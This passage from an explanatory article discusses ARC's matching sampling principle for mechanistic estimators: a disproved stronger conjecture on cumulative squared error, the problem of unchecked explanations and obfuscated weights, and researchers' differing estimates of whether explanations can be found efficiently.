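These results show that the approach extends beyond networks. But these problems are all random, with nothing to explain, so they don't test whether short explanations exist or whether they help.

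### A stronger conjecture fails

The principle would be trivial if G did not have to be mechanistic, because sampling itself meets the time and error bounds on average. Only the word "mechanistic" makes the conjecture substantive, and ARC has not formally defined it. One option would be to replace the word with a measurable property. If deductive estimators always did strictly better than sampling, researchers could search for estimators that did so and hope that they turned out to be deductive.

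Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report what happened to this idea. Their measure, the cumulative squared error, in essence adds up an estimator's squared errors at budgets of one run, two runs, three runs and so on. For sampling, the total is

σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which grows without limit, although slowly. It reaches about 7.5σ² after 1,000 terms and 14.4σ² after a million. For the total to be finite, the error has to shrink slightly faster than 1/N, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup over sampling. The deductive estimator for the circuit with 1,024 relevant settings has a total of about 1/8. The total would be about the same for a circuit with any larger number of coin-toss outputs.

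The stronger conjecture was that some deductive estimator always achieves a finite total. Hilton and colleagues found estimators that do so for several problems, including the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula and certain sums of products over random arrays of numbers. They had worked for about six months and were about to publish when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC. ARC verified it in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts how many values an estimator looks up. Extending it to running time may require assuming that certain computations are hard, so Hilton and colleagues describe their main conjecture as "very likely false".

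The counterexample does not rule out the original principle, because the principle allows ties. An estimator with exactly the same error as sampling at every budget has an infinite total but still satisfies the matching sampling principle. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only slight evidence against the principle. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, attributes a bolder belief to the organisation, that deductive estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem. The counterexample is more of a problem for this belief, although an advantage smaller than a logarithmic one may still be possible.

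The measure would have been an imperfect substitute for "mechanistic" anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often have a finite total without being deductive. The project took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now call it a strategic mistake, partly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

### Explanations that nobody can check

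The principle does not require G to check that π is true. Suppose a training algorithm tries a huge number of random parameter settings and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests. The final parameters contain no short proof that they are unusual. The explaining algorithm followed the search, so it can report that the parameters are an extreme case, but G has to use that report without checking it. ARC estimates that a version with checkable explanations would have to multiply the time allowed for G by the length of θ. For a network with a million parameters, G would get at least a million times as long, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

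ARC replies that the train-and-explain version already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs, so people can trust the explaining algorithm without checking each explanation. This seems adequate for a developer who runs both algorithms honestly, but it is less reassuring for a regulator who receives only the finished model and its explanation, because the regulator would also have to trust that the developer ran the right algorithm.

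Most cryptographers believe that obfuscation can hide everything about a program except its outputs from any efficient observer. Dunbar and Aaronson cite this possibility as one reason why model internals have been hard to analyse theoretically. If someone obfuscated a network in this way, a deductive estimator that had only the weights would find no structure to use.

This does not refute the principle, since the original, unscrambled program could serve as the explanation. But nobody could recover that program from the scrambled weights. Winer proposes watching training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears. If training first produced a readable mechanism and later scrambled it, the explaining algorithm would already have a copy.

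The remedy requires access to training from the beginning. Matolcsi points out that a company might only be doing further training on a model it built years earlier, and ARC might then have to ask the company to retrain it from scratch.

### The cost of finding an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has long regarded finding explanations as the riskiest part of its plan. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC said there was "no simple intuitive story" for why finding them should be tractable.

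Matolcsi mainly worries that the search could take far more computation than training. For example, a language model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the theory of gravity that connects them. A search rewarded for good explanations might derive Newton's theory, from which we would learn nothing about the model. It could use up the available computation on such questions before reaching anything relevant to deception. Matolcsi thought that ARC had no good plan for directing the search towards relevant questions.

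ARC replied in 2026 that nobody has to choose what to explain. The explanation should cover only the structure that training put into the model, and the estimator should work through the many unstructured details when it runs, as with the 1,024 settings of the circuit. For a model with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation of about the same size that helps answer typical questions about the model. A very specific question might need some additional advice. This proposal clarifies what the search for an explanation should find, but does not show that the search would be fast enough.

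Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He argues for the second claim on the grounds that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably been able to explain them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it can find their explanations too.

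The 432-parameter network is a warning sign, because gradient descent found it and ARC has not explained it despite substantial effort. But people did most of that work by hand, whereas Christiano hopes for an automated search.

Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals lower still, at about 10%, because ARC also has to handle real-world data and finish before more capable AI overtakes it. Matolcsi, who put the usual estimate within ARC at 10–20%, gave the ambitious plan a probability of about zero, while conceding that this might sound overconfident. Neither figure is the probability that the matching sampling principle is true, since suitable explanations could exist without anyone finding them in time. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
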